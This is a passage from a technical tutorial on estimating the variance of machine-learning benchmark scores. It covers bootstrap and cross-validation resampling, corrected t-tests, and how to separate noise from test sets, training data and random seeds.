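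The chance that a given image is in the training draw is

1 − (1 − 1/6,000)^4,000 = 0.487

Each replicate trains on about 2,920 distinct images per class, or 29,200 in all, compared with 50,000 in the official training set. These images are a smaller share of the data than the 63.2% usual for a bootstrap, because each replicate makes only 4,000 draws from the 6,000 images in each class.

Drawing class by class, known as stratified sampling, keeps the classes equal, as they are in the original dataset. Bouthillier and colleagues did not stratify the language tasks, where the classes were already unequal. The class proportions therefore varied between replicates, which added some noise, but they would also vary between newly collected datasets.

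The BERT results cover only fine-tuning, because every replicate began from the same pretrained network and only the small classifier on top had new initial weights. The protein task had no out-of-bag examples, because its training, validation and test sets were already separate datasets and Bouthillier and colleagues resampled each one on its own.

With hyperparameters fixed, they found that resampling the data moved the scores more than any other single source of noise. The case for resampling also rests on how holding some of the noise fixed affects an average.

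### Tuning once or a hundred times

Step 3 of the algorithm takes the most compute. If each hyperparameter search tries T settings, then k replicates need about k × T training runs. With 100 replicates and 200 settings, that is 20,000 runs. Bouthillier and colleagues call the average of k such scores the *ideal estimator*. Searching once and reusing the best settings in every replicate takes only k + T runs, or 300. In their experiments, 100 replicates took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search, a 51-fold reduction.

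A single search has a statistical cost, which they explain with the formula for the variance of an average. If each score has variance V and any two scores have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

The variance of the average score shrinks towards zero as runs are added if the scores are independent, but if they have a positive correlation ρ, it stays above ρ × V, where V is the variance of a single score. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.1. The average of 100 runs then has a standard deviation of 0.66 points, compared with 0.20 if the runs were independent. That is about as precise as the average of nine independent runs, and adding more correlated runs could never match the precision of more than ten.

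Anything that all the runs share makes their scores correlated. If the single hyperparameter search settles on a learning rate that suits one split but lowers accuracy by a point on most others, all 100 runs score about a point low, and averaging them cannot reveal the error. Another team that ran its own search would find a different learning rate and get a different average. A shared test set has the same effect, because a hard set of items lowers every score.

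Varying more factors between runs, such as the data split and the hyperparameters, widens the spread of single scores but makes their average more repeatable. This seems paradoxical at first. Runs that share a split or a set of hyperparameters tend to have similar scores, so their spread is narrow and their average looks precise, but that average would change more if someone repeated the whole experiment from the beginning.

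To measure the effect, Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the single-search experiment 20 times, each time with a new search and up to 100 runs, and computed how much the averages varied. They did this with three kinds of variation between the runs:

| What changed between the 100 runs | Number of ideal-estimator runs with the same precision |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 at best |
| Bootstrap sample of the data only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
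| Everything except the hyperparameters | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

All three designs need the same amount of training, so with the common practice of changing only the initial weights, 100 runs were equivalent to at most two. Bootstrapping the data and changing the seeds was the best of the low-compute designs.

The range in the last row also shows the limits of the shortcut. The protein task was the only one where 100 runs with a single search matched 100 runs of the ideal estimator, and Bouthillier and colleagues suspect that this is because tuning added little noise there. On the least favourable task, even the best low-compute design did only as well as two runs of the ideal estimator. The shortcut also breaks the rule in step 3, because examples that guided the single search can appear in the test sets of later replicates. With three or four hyperparameters, this probably inflates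 the scores only slightly, but a team that tries thousands of configurations has more reason to worry.

The formula treats the ideal estimator's runs as independent, which they are, given the dataset. But they all draw on the same examples, which also limits what averaging can achieve.

### Comparing two methods

Most researchers run benchmarks to find out which of two methods is better. Hothorn et al. and Bouthillier et al. recommend pairing the methods by training them on the same bootstrap samples and testing them on the same out-of-bag examples. Bouthillier et al. also recommend using the same seeds for both methods where that makes sense. Pairing the initial weights of two different network designs achieves little but does no harm.

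Pairing cancels much of the difficulty that both methods share, as it does when two models are compared on one fixed test set. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, the difference between the methods' scores has a standard deviation of 3.4 points when they are unpaired and 1.9 when they are paired.

Hothorn and colleagues apply their permutation test to the average of these differences, and with enough replicates it will detect a difference of any size. To try to separate real but trivial differences from useful ones, Bouthillier and colleagues estimate P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B on a random replicate. Their estimate is the share of paired replicates in which A scores higher. If the methods are equally good, P(A > B) should be about 0.5.

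They then compute a 95% interval for this probability with another bootstrap, which resamples the pairs of scores and needs no training. They accept A as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above a threshold, for which they recommend 0.75. The first condition makes chance alone an unlikely explanation, and the second ensures that the data are at least compatible with an advantage worth having.

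If A wins 20 of 29 replicates, a share of 0.69, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86 and A passes both tests. With 19 wins, the lower end falls to 0.48 and A fails. If A wins 62 of 100 replicates, the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.71. A is almost certainly better than B, but by too little to meet the standard.

The number 29 comes from a formula for the number of runs that each method needs:

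N = ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)) )²

Here γ is the threshold, and the two values of 1.645 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a true advantage. The formula gives 28.9 runs for a γ of 0.75, about 180 for 0.6, and more than 700 for 0.55. Most researchers who train neural networks therefore cannot do enough runs to reliably detect an improvement that shows up in only 55% of replicates.

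The formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within matched pairs uses less of the information. If A's true chance of winning a replicate is 0.75, it will win fewer than 20 out of 29 about 17% of the time, so the chance of missing the difference is about 17%, not 5%. Researchers who count matched pairs should plan for more than 29 pairs.

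Bouthillier and colleagues tested their criterion in a simulation. They took the means and variances from their five tasks, generated normally distributed scores for two imaginary methods, and varied the true P(A > B) from 0.4 to 1. They compared the criterion with two common practices, judging from a single run of each method and judging from the average of 50 runs. In both cases, they counted A as better only if it led by about two standard deviations, the typical size of published improvements.

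| Way of deciding | False alarms | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Single run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B) over 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The result in the last row held reasonably well even when all 50 runs shared one hyperparameter search, though a new search for each run worked better.

The comparison somewhat favors the new criterion. If the scores are normal and independent, a lead of two standard deviations means that A wins about 92% of replicates. A rule that requires that lead will miss nearly every case where A wins between 75% and 92% of replicates, however carefully the researcher averages. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the main problem with comparing averages, and that a t-test avoids it by adjusting its threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation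 is therefore better evidence against fixed margins than against averages.

The threshold of 0.75 is a convention that Bouthillier and colleagues chose because it separated noise from published improvements on their five tasks. They leave it to each research community to set its own, and suggest a higher threshold when many methods are compared.

P(A > B) also depends on the size of the test sets. If A is truly one point more accurate than B, and the paired difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, all from test sampling, A wins about 70% of replicates. With test sets four times as large, the standard deviation halves and A wins about 85%, although neither method has changed. Researchers who report a win rate should therefore also report the average difference in accuracy.

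## The case for repeated splits without replacement

A researcher can also redraw the training and test data many times without duplicating any example. This is cross-validation, which Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues describe as the most popular way to resample a dataset for evaluation, with the bootstrap as the usual alternative. It is still rare in some fields. Eve and colleagues cite a survey of reviews covering 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used it.

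### Folds and random splits

In K-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the dataset, divides it into K equal parts called folds, and trains K models, each on all the folds but one. She tests each model on the fold left out of its training. With 1,000 emails and five folds, each model trains on 800 emails, and every email is used for testing exactly once. The number of folds determines the size of the test sets, so ten folds give test sets of 100 emails. To train more models with test sets of the same size, she reshuffles the emails and repeats the procedure. This is called repeated K-fold cross-validation.

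With repeated random splits, she instead draws a new set of 200 test emails in every round, independently of the earlier rounds. Some emails end up in the test set more often than others, but she can stop after any round or add more. This version is called ShuffleSplit in the scikit-learn library.

The best argument for both versions is that it is clear what they estimate. The score from a single random split is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's expected error with 800 training emails. So is the average over any number of splits, because an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased even when they are correlated. (If the researcher stratifies the splits, to keep the class proportions equal, this holds only approximately.)

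A bootstrap training set does not resemble a fresh sample of any size from the source, because it contains too many repeated examples. The repeats also complicate tuning, because an ordinary division of the training set can put copies of the same example in both the training and validation parts. This cannot happen when the examples are distinct.

The guarantee applies to training on 800 emails, though, and the researcher probably wants to know how the procedure does when it trains on all 1,000. She can narrow the gap by training on 900 and testing on 100. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues report a consensus across studies that ten-fold cross-validation generally gives reliable estimates in practice. Those studies include Ron Kohavi's 1995 comparison of cross-validation with the bootstrap.

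### A floor under the variance

Let σ² be the variance of the score from a single random split, and τ the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset. The sum of K scores has K variance terms and K(K − 1) covariance terms. Dividing by K² gives the variance of their average:

Var(average) = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × τ = τ + (σ² − τ)/K

This is the same formula that gave the limit for runs sharing one hyperparameter search, with τ now standing for the correlation times the variance. As K grows, the last term approaches zero, leaving only τ.

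In this case the shared factor is the dataset. Once the researcher has her 1,000 emails, the random splits are independent, so their scores can be correlated only through the emails. If she collected unusually hard emails, the scores will be low on most splits. The covariance τ equals the variance, across datasets, of the average score over all possible splits. More splits bring her estimate closer to that average for her own dataset, but only more emails would bring the average closer to the true score.

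To put a number on τ, Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, a conference paper whose full version appeared in 2003, made a simplifying assumption. They supposed that the loss on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples are in the training set. Two scores can then move together only because of the test items they share. Two random test sets of 200, drawn from 1,000 emails, have 40 emails in common on average. If the loss on one email has variance s², the variance of one score is s²/200, and the covariance of two scores is

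40 × s² / 200² = s²/1,000

The correlation is the ratio of the two, 0.2, which is the share of the data used for testing. In general,

τ ≈ σ² × n_te / (n_tr + n_te)

where n_tr and n_te are the sizes of the training and test sets.

The floor of s²/1,000 is also the variance of a single test on 1,000 fresh emails, so under this assumption cross-validation can at best match a test set as large as the whole dataset. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the estimate from one split has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Averaging five random splits lowers it to 1.3, averaging 100 lowers it to 0.97, and no number of splits lowers it below 0.95.

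### The same floor under the bootstrap

Bootstrap replicates are independent given the dataset in the same way, so the same formula applies. Two out-of-bag sets of about 368 emails have about 135 emails in common. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, the covariance between two replicates is 135 × s²/368², which is again about s²/1,000.

This is why replicates beyond the first 50 would have done so little for Efron and Tibshirani's estimate.

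Hothorn and colleagues preferred bootstrap samples to folds because the samples are independent. Random splits are independent too, so this is a fair argument against folds but not against random splits.

### A test that allows for the shared data

Suppose a researcher compares two methods on 20 random 80/20 splits. Method B leads by 1 point on average, and the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An ordinary t-test treats the differences as independent, so the standard error is 1.5/√20 = 0.34 points and B's lead is almost three standard errors. With 1,000 splits, the same lead would be 21 standard errors, although the researcher has collected no new data.

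Nadeau and Bengio's *corrected resampled t-test* replaces the factor 1/K in the variance with a larger one:

t = d / √( (1/K + n_te/n_tr) × S² )

Here d is the average difference and S² is the sample variance of the K differences. The extra term follows from the formula for the floor. The differences within one dataset have an expected sample variance of only σ² − τ, because their average already includes whatever they share. If τ is a fraction t of σ², the true variance of the average is (σ² − τ) × (1/K + t/(1 − t)), and t/(1 − t) is n_te/n_tr.

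In the example, n_te/n_tr is 0.25, so the standard error is 1.5 × √(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.82 points and B's lead is 1.2 standard errors. With 1,000 splits, the lead would be 1.3 standard errors. The correction needs no extra training, but it depends on the assumption about τ and can be too large or too small.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a method that takes more computation. The researcher divides the dataset into two halves and cross-validates within each. The halves share no examples, so half the squared difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the variance at that smaller size. The researcher repeats this with five to ten different divisions. Nadeau and Bengio expected the resulting estimate to be too high for the full dataset, because models trained on less data tend to vary more, so the test should be conservative.

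They tried these tests on a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000 examples, drawing 500 samples of 300 examples each and comparing a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. At a nominal 10% level, the uncorrected test over many splits far too often found differences that did not exist, at a rate they called "ridiculously high". Both new tests kept close to 10%, and gained little power beyond about 15 splits. Neither test solves the problem in general. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every source of data, which is one reason that error bars from resampling remain contested.

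### What 200 splits achieved

Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, splitting more than a few times gains little. With 20% of the data held out, five random splits bring the variance within a factor of two of its floor, and a single pass of five-fold cross-validation would reach the floor. Eve and colleagues tested whether real learning methods behave this way.

They measure the benefit of more splits as a *sample gain*. For each split, they take the test score and subtract the true error of that split's model, estimated on a very large separate set. The difference is the error due to the small test set. They average this over K splits, repeat the procedure on many independent datasets, and calculate the variance of the averages. The sample gain is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to have the same variance. With test sets of 250 examples and a sample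 gain of 4, cross-validation is as precise in this respect as one split with 1,000 test examples.

To measure the true errors they needed far more data than an ordinary benchmark has, so they generated some of it and took the rest from large public datasets:

- In the simulations, the task was to predict a number from five features. They created 1,000 datasets of 1,250 examples, divided each into 1,000 for training and 250 for testing up to 200 times, and used 100,000 more examples to find the true errors.
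- For image classification, they used small patches of lymph-node tissue that may or may not show cancer. They drew 50 small datasets, split each 20 times, and kept 244,912 images for the true errors.
- For text, they fine-tuned three language models to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, again with 50 datasets and 20 splits, and kept 600,000 reviews.

The simulations gave these sample gains:

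| Method | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (an average of 200 randomised trees) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features (a linear model on 50 randomly generated features) | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Ridge regression and ExtraTrees stopped near 5, as expected under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, because the whole dataset is five times as large as one test set. The other two methods went far past 5. The assumption fails for them because their loss on an example depends heavily on the training set and random numbers used to produce the model. Two models tested on the same example often disagree, so a second test on that example provides new information. This is the smoothing effect that Efron and Tibshirani found in the bootstrap.

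On the real data, gains after 20 splits ranged from about 6 to 11 for seven neural networks, including 7.4 for BERT. These figures are rough because there were only 50 datasets; the 95% interval for BERT was 5.2 to 11.1. Repeated five-fold cross-validation gave gains similar to those from random splits after 20 rounds. Tuning the small neural network's hyperparameters separately within each training set raised its gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, probably because the search selected different settings on different splits.

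The sample gain covers only test-sampling noise, because Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own true error. This removes the variation that arises when a dataset yields unusually good or bad models. They note that the covariance between raw scores is typically ten to a thousand times what remains after the subtraction. Part of this gap must come from the simulations, which draw a new underlying relationship for every dataset, but the gain leaves out this variation on real data too. A gain of 15 therefore does not make the average score 15 times better as an estimate of the procedure's expected error.

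### Deciding after three splits whether to go on

Researchers with an ordinary dataset cannot compute a sample gain, because they have no enormous spare test set. Eve and colleagues offer them a substitute that uses only the splits they have already run. For each pair of splits, the researcher finds the examples that were in both test sets and computes the correlation between the two models' losses on them. She averages this over the pairs and multiplies it by the share of data held out. The result is the *redundancy*, ω, and it predicts the gain roughly as

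gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1) × ω)

If the models nearly always fail on the same examples, with a correlation of 0.9, then ω is 0.18 and the gain is about 4.5 after 20 splits and 5.4 after 200, so there is little reason to run more than 20. With a correlation of 0.3, ω is 0.06 and the gain is about 9 after 20 splits and 15 after 200.

Eve and colleagues tested the rule on 243 combinations of simulated data and learning method, using a design fixed in advance, and ran each combination on 50 datasets. They computed the redundancy after three splits and then continued to 200. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy, none belonged to a combination with a gain of 8 or more after 20 splits. Low redundancy was a weaker signal, since only 34% of runs in the lowest third belonged to a combination with a gain of at least 7. Redundancy is therefore useful mainly for deciding to stop. It worked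 at least as well on the tissue images, where redundancy and gain had a rank correlation of −0.90 across 36 combinations of network, training size and metric.

The method needs a metric that averages over examples, such as accuracy or squared error. It also needs more than about 20 labelled examples, because otherwise two test sets rarely overlap enough.

### Twenty splits or twenty seeds

Many neural-network papers report several training runs on a fixed split, so the fairest comparison gives both designs the same number of runs. Eve and colleagues did this on simulated data with 100 training examples. One design trained 20 times on a single split with different seeds, and the other trained once on each of 20 random splits. They repeated both on 1,000 datasets and compared the standard deviations of the average test error, again after subtracting the models' true errors.

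Resplitting cut the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7 to 2 for every method tested. Ridge regression doesn't depend on a seed, so 20 runs on one split give the same result 20 times. The random-features model did benefit from repeated runs, because two fits to the same data got different test examples wrong. Its gain was 2.3 from 20 seeds but 9.3 from 20 splits, because new seeds cannot average out an unlucky choice of test examples.

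This agrees with what Bouthillier and colleagues found with bootstrap samples on larger tasks, and it supports redrawing the data with or without replacement.

### When a better average loses most of the splits

Eve and colleagues also checked how often cross-validation ranked two methods correctly, using the average scores on the very large test sets as the true ranking. On the tissue images, with datasets of 300, one network was truly 0.9 points more accurate than another. A single split ranked them correctly in 46% of the 50 datasets, and 20 splits did so in 82%.

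With 3,000 reviews for training and validation, BERT's average accuracy was about half a point higher than that of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of similar size. Yet XLM-RoBERTa came first on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, and a larger test set did not help BERT. XLM-RoBERTa was usually a little better, but some of its training runs failed badly and lowered its average. With 20 splits, the average included these failures, and BERT came first in 56% of the datasets, compared with 24% for a single split.

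Twenty splits found the order by average score 56% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. It is also debatable whether that order is the right one. Someone who trains a model once and has to use the result should prefer BERT, but someone who can spot a failed run and start again would do better with XLM-RoBERTa. Bouthillier and colleagues' criterion, which counts how often one method beats the other, would probably favour XLM-RoBERTa too. A plot of all the scores shows both XLM-RoBERTa's usual advantage and its occasional failures, and a researcher can draw one from random splits as easily as from bootstrap replicates.

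It is also much easier to rank models correctly than to show that the differences between them are significant. Eve and colleagues applied the corrected t-test to single datasets of tissue images, in 14 comparisons where the networks truly differed. With 20 splits, the test never detected the difference in nine of the comparisons, and its detection rate reached about 30% in only two. Yet at the two largest dataset sizes, the 20-split averages ranked the weakest network last every time. The test rarely reported a difference when they compared a network with itself, so it controlled false positives, but the n_te/n_tr term leaves it little power on small datasets, however many splits the researcher runs.

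### With or without replacement

A bootstrap differs from 80/20 splits in both the size of its test sets and the presence of duplicates in its training sets. To isolate the effect of the duplicates, a researcher with 1,000 emails can draw 632 without replacement for training and test on the other 368. The training sets then have as many distinct emails as a typical bootstrap sample, and any two of them overlap about as much as two bootstrap samples do.

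The larger test sets are a real advantage when there is compute for only a few runs, but the bootstrap shares it with these 63/37 splits. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, the variance of the average score, as a multiple of its floor, is

| Scheme | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 splits | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Random 63/37 splits, or the bootstrap | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated for 20 runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

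Five-fold cross-validation does best because it tests every email equally often. The differences between the schemes nearly vanish after 20 runs, and for unstable methods the assumption is too crude to rank the schemes reliably. Eve and colleagues found weak evidence of the pattern on the tissue images, where one network gained 6.3 after a single five-fold pass and 3.5 after five random splits. The advantage was much smaller for two other networks.

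Sampling with replacement gives a training set of nominal size n, which matters because some training recipes depend on the number of rows. With fewer rows, a neural network takes fewer gradient steps in each pass through the data, and a fixed penalty on large coefficients has more effect. With 1,000 rows in every bootstrap sample, these settings have the same effect as when the researcher trains on the full dataset. Splitting cannot do this, because a training set of 1,000 distinct emails would leave nothing for testing.

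The extra rows in a bootstrap sample are copies. In a typical sample of 1,000 emails, about 368 appear once, 184 appear twice and 80 appear three times or more. The learning method gives the repeated emails extra weight for no reason connected with the task. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that lets the three closest examples vote may count three copies of the same email. For a method whose settings don't depend on the number of rows, random 63/37 splits provide equally large test sets and make it just as easy to add runs, without the arbitrary weights.

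## Which source of noise the spread of scores measures

Resampling, with or without replacement, gives the researcher a list of scores and their standard deviation. The scores differ because each replicate trains on different examples, uses a different seed and tests on different items. A standard deviation of 2.4 points could mean that the procedure produces models of uneven quality, or that the models are all about equally good and the test sets are small.

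### Three variances in one number

Statisticians separate such mixtures with the law of total variance, which Eve and colleagues apply to benchmark scores. If f is the trained model and Err(f) is its true error, then

Var(score) = E[ Var(score | f) ] + Var( Err(f) )

The expression E[ Var(score | f) ] is test-sampling noise. To measure it, one would test a single model on many test sets, compute the variance of its scores, and average this variance over many models. Var( Err(f) ) is how much the models really differ, and the same law divides it again. With S for the training set,

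Var( Err(f) ) = Var( E[Err(f) | S] ) + E[ Var(Err(f) | S) ]

E[Err(f) | S] is the average true error of the models that different seeds would produce from S. Its variance from one training set to another is training-data noise. The remaining variance is training randomness, the variance between models trained on the same set with different seeds.

The same division applies to a model's individual predictions. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) call the two parts data variability and procedural variability, and point out that procedural variability would remain even with infinite data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses a version of the law that covers a family of loss functions, including squared error.

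Take the earlier example of 50 bootstrap replicates on 1,000 emails. The out-of-bag sets held about 368 emails, which gave a test-sampling standard deviation of 1.9 points at 85% accuracy, and the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose that the 1.5 consists of 1.2 points from the training sets and 0.9 from the seeds. Variances add and standard deviations don't, so the total is

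√(1.86² + 1.2² + 0.9²) = 2.4 points

Test-sampling noise makes up 61% of the variance, training-data noise 25% and training randomness 14%. Using the 2.4 points to measure how much the models vary would overstate that variation by more than half.

The three sources of noise also have different remedies. Larger test sets reduce only test-sampling noise. More training data usually reduces training-data noise. Using a more stable training recipe or averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the noise from training randomness.

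### Several seeds on each training set

To separate the parts, a researcher can use a nested design, with several seeds inside each training set:

1. Set aside a test set before any resampling, and use it for every model.
2. Draw B bootstrap samples from the remaining data.
3. Train R models on each bootstrap sample, changing only the seed.
4. Score all B × R models on the test set.

Every model is tested on the same items, so having many hard items lowers all the scores together and adds nothing to their spread. With out-of-bag testing, the models would be tested on different items, because each bootstrap sample leaves out different examples. Differences between test sets would then look like differences between training sets.

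Suppose the researcher has 1,000 emails for training and another 2,000 for testing. She draws four bootstrap samples, trains three models on each, and gets these accuracies:

| Bootstrap sample | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 0.36 |
| B | 86.4 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 0.39 |
| C | 83.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 0.48 |
| D | 85.9 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 0.49 |

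The average of the four variances, 0.43, estimates the seed variance, so the standard deviation from seeds is 0.66 points. The four means have a variance of 0.807. This is too high as an estimate of the data variance, because each mean covers only three seeds and still carries a third of the seed variance. The correction is

data variance = (variance of the set means) − (seed variance)/R = 0.807 − 0.43/3 = 0.66

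which gives a standard deviation of 0.81 points. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, state the formula behind this for networks trained on identical data. If one averages the predictions of M such networks, the variance of the average is the data variance plus the seed variance divided by M. Adding networks shrinks the seed part only.

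Four training sets are too few for a reliable answer. If the set means are roughly normal, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 3.3 points. When the two variances are similar, the best use of a limited number of runs is two seeds on each of many training sets. The estimate of the data variance can be negative when the true value is small, in which case it is usually reported as zero.

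Nesting also works for other pairs of noise sources, such as the training seed and the seed used in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) pairs each training seed with several unlearning seeds and divides the variance between the two stages. Repeating unlearning on a single trained model would miss any variance that comes from the training seed.

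### Items that only some runs get wrong

The fixed test set does not remove test-sampling noise completely, because part of it shows up as differences between seeds. To see how, let q be the chance that a run of the procedure gets a particular item wrong. Some emails have a q near 0, some near 1 and some in between. Let p be the average of q over all emails, which is the expected error of the procedure. Then

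p(1 − p) = E[ q(1 − q) ] + Var(q)

This holds because the right-hand side expands to E[q] − E[q²] + E[q²] − p², which is p − p². Dividing the left-hand side by the number of test items m gives the binomial variance of a score.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 emails, every run gets the same 850 right and the same 50 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 100 right. The expected error is 10%, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. Only those 100 emails contribute to E[q(1 − q)], which is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The remaining 0.065 is Var(q).

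Suppose we train many models and test them all on the same 1,000 emails. The number of coin-toss emails that a model gets wrong has a standard deviation of 5, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the tosses are independent, every model has the same true error of 10%, and scores differ between seeds only because the test set is finite.

Drawing a new test set for each model would raise the standard deviation to 0.95 points. The increase comes from Var(q), because some test sets contain more of the 50 hopeless emails than others. Retraining with new seeds and scoring on the same test set never measures this part of the variance, however many seeds the researcher tries. Eve and colleagues make the same distinction when they explain why new seeds help less than new splits.

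The seed variance of 0.43 in the nested example therefore needs another look. Keller Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, gives an unbiased estimate of how much the models' true errors vary:

Var( Err(f) ) ≈ m/(m − 1) × ( variance of the scores − (1/m²) × Σ q(1 − q) )

The sum runs over the test items, and the researcher estimates each q from the share of runs that got the item wrong. The calculation requires no extra training, but she has to save every model's answer to every item.

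Two-class problems allow a shortcut that doesn't need several runs. Take all the emails that 30% of the runs label as junk. If 30% of them really are junk, the procedure is *calibrated* on that group, and its average error on the group is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 2q(1 − q). If the procedure is calibrated on every such group, averaging over all emails gives E[ q(1 − q) ] = p/2, so the variance between runs is p/(2m). Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks made from the CIFAR-10 images. It predicted the variance almost perfectly, while the binomial formula consistently overestimated it.

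In the nested example, p is about 0.152 and m is 2,000, so p/(2m) corresponds to a variance of 0.38 squared percentage points, which is nearly all of the 0.43. The standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds would be only about 0.2 points, compared with the 0.66 that the table seemed to show.

### How much trained networks really differ

Jordan measured these quantities by training a small image-recognition network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. After 64 passes through the training data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, while the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points.

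Jordan checked this by dividing the test images into two halves and taking the quarter of the networks with the best scores on one half. On the other half, those networks were only 0.02 points better than average. Choosing the best of many seeds would therefore have raised the score on the images used for choosing, with almost no improvement on new images.

The networks made different mistakes, and the mistakes cancelled out. For instance, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Across the whole test set, treating the errors as independent predicted the spread of scores well.

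These figures also give a rough split of the binomial variance. At 94.42% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.053. The variance between runs implies that E[q(1 − q)] is about 0.021, which leaves 0.032 for Var(q). So about 40% of the test-sampling noise was visible as variation between runs on the fixed test set, and about 60% was not.

Jordan found similar results on ImageNet, where the standard deviation of the true accuracy was 0.034 points. There were three kinds of exception:

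- **Short training.** After only four passes through CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 for the true accuracy, so nearly all of the spread was real.
- **Unstable fine-tuning.** Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set and 0.21 in true accuracy. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08.
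- **Unfamiliar test data.** The ImageNet networks were nearly equal on ordinary photographs but differed more on sketches of the same objects, with a true standard deviation of 0.257 points.

The spread of test-set accuracy can be a poor guide to the spread of true accuracy. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of the true accuracy became five times as large.

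The spread that independent errors cause between runs can be roughly bounded without item-level records. Its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/m), since q(1 − q) is never more than 0.25. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports the accuracy of fine-tuned language models over five seeds. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the variance was 18.22, a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The bound is 3.0 points for 277 items, the size of RTE's public validation set, so the models probably differed in quality, although five seeds give only a rough estimate. On COPA, a task about causes and effects, the standard deviation was 3.6 points. The bound is 5.0 points for the 100 questions in COPA's validation set, so independent errors could account for the whole spread.

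### Adding seed noise to test noise

Researchers who can't afford to bootstrap the training data sometimes estimate the test and seed parts separately and add them. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, trains each detector with three seeds and computes the squared standard error of the average score as

SE² = V + s²/3

where V is the variance from a test-set bootstrap and s² is the variance between seeds. With so few seeds, s² is itself very uncertain, so the study builds its intervals from a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. They extend 4.3 standard errors either way, compared with the usual 1.96.

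This sum counts the variance from the coin-toss items twice, because those items add to both the test-set bootstrap variance and the variance between seeds. For three seeds and 10,000 test images, Jordan's CIFAR-10 figures give a correct standard error of about 0.198 points, while the sum gives about 0.215. The resulting interval is about 9% too wide, which does little harm. Leaving out the seed variance would be worse in cases such as the larger BERT.

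If there is only one run per model, s² has to be estimated from other data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, pools the seed variance from the training conditions that had several seeds and applies it to those that had one. This assumes that all the conditions have the same seed variance, which can be badly wrong, as Jordan's two BERT models show.

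A more complete approach treats the test items as a source of noise in their own right. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares game-playing agents with and without memory, and has every trained agent play every test map several times. Its model contains four variances: between training seeds, between maps, from particular seeds doing better on particular maps, and from replaying the same map with the same agent. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r replays, the variance of the average score is

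σ²(seed)/n_s + σ²(map)/n_m + σ²(seed × map)/(n_s × n_m) + σ²(replay)/(n_s × n_m × n_r)

A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same item has no replay noise. The map variance corresponds to Var(q), and the seed variance to the variance of the true errors. The seed × map term is the remaining variance, which comes from the coin tosses. It is divided by the number of seeds times the number of items, so it counts only once here.

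None of these error bars includes training-data noise, because the models in each condition learned from the same training set.

### Two rankings of the same noise

Two studies of neural networks seem to disagree about whether data or seeds add more variance to scores. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of noise at a time on their five tasks, with 200 runs for each source. Bootstrapping the data produced the largest variance. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as reordering the training examples.

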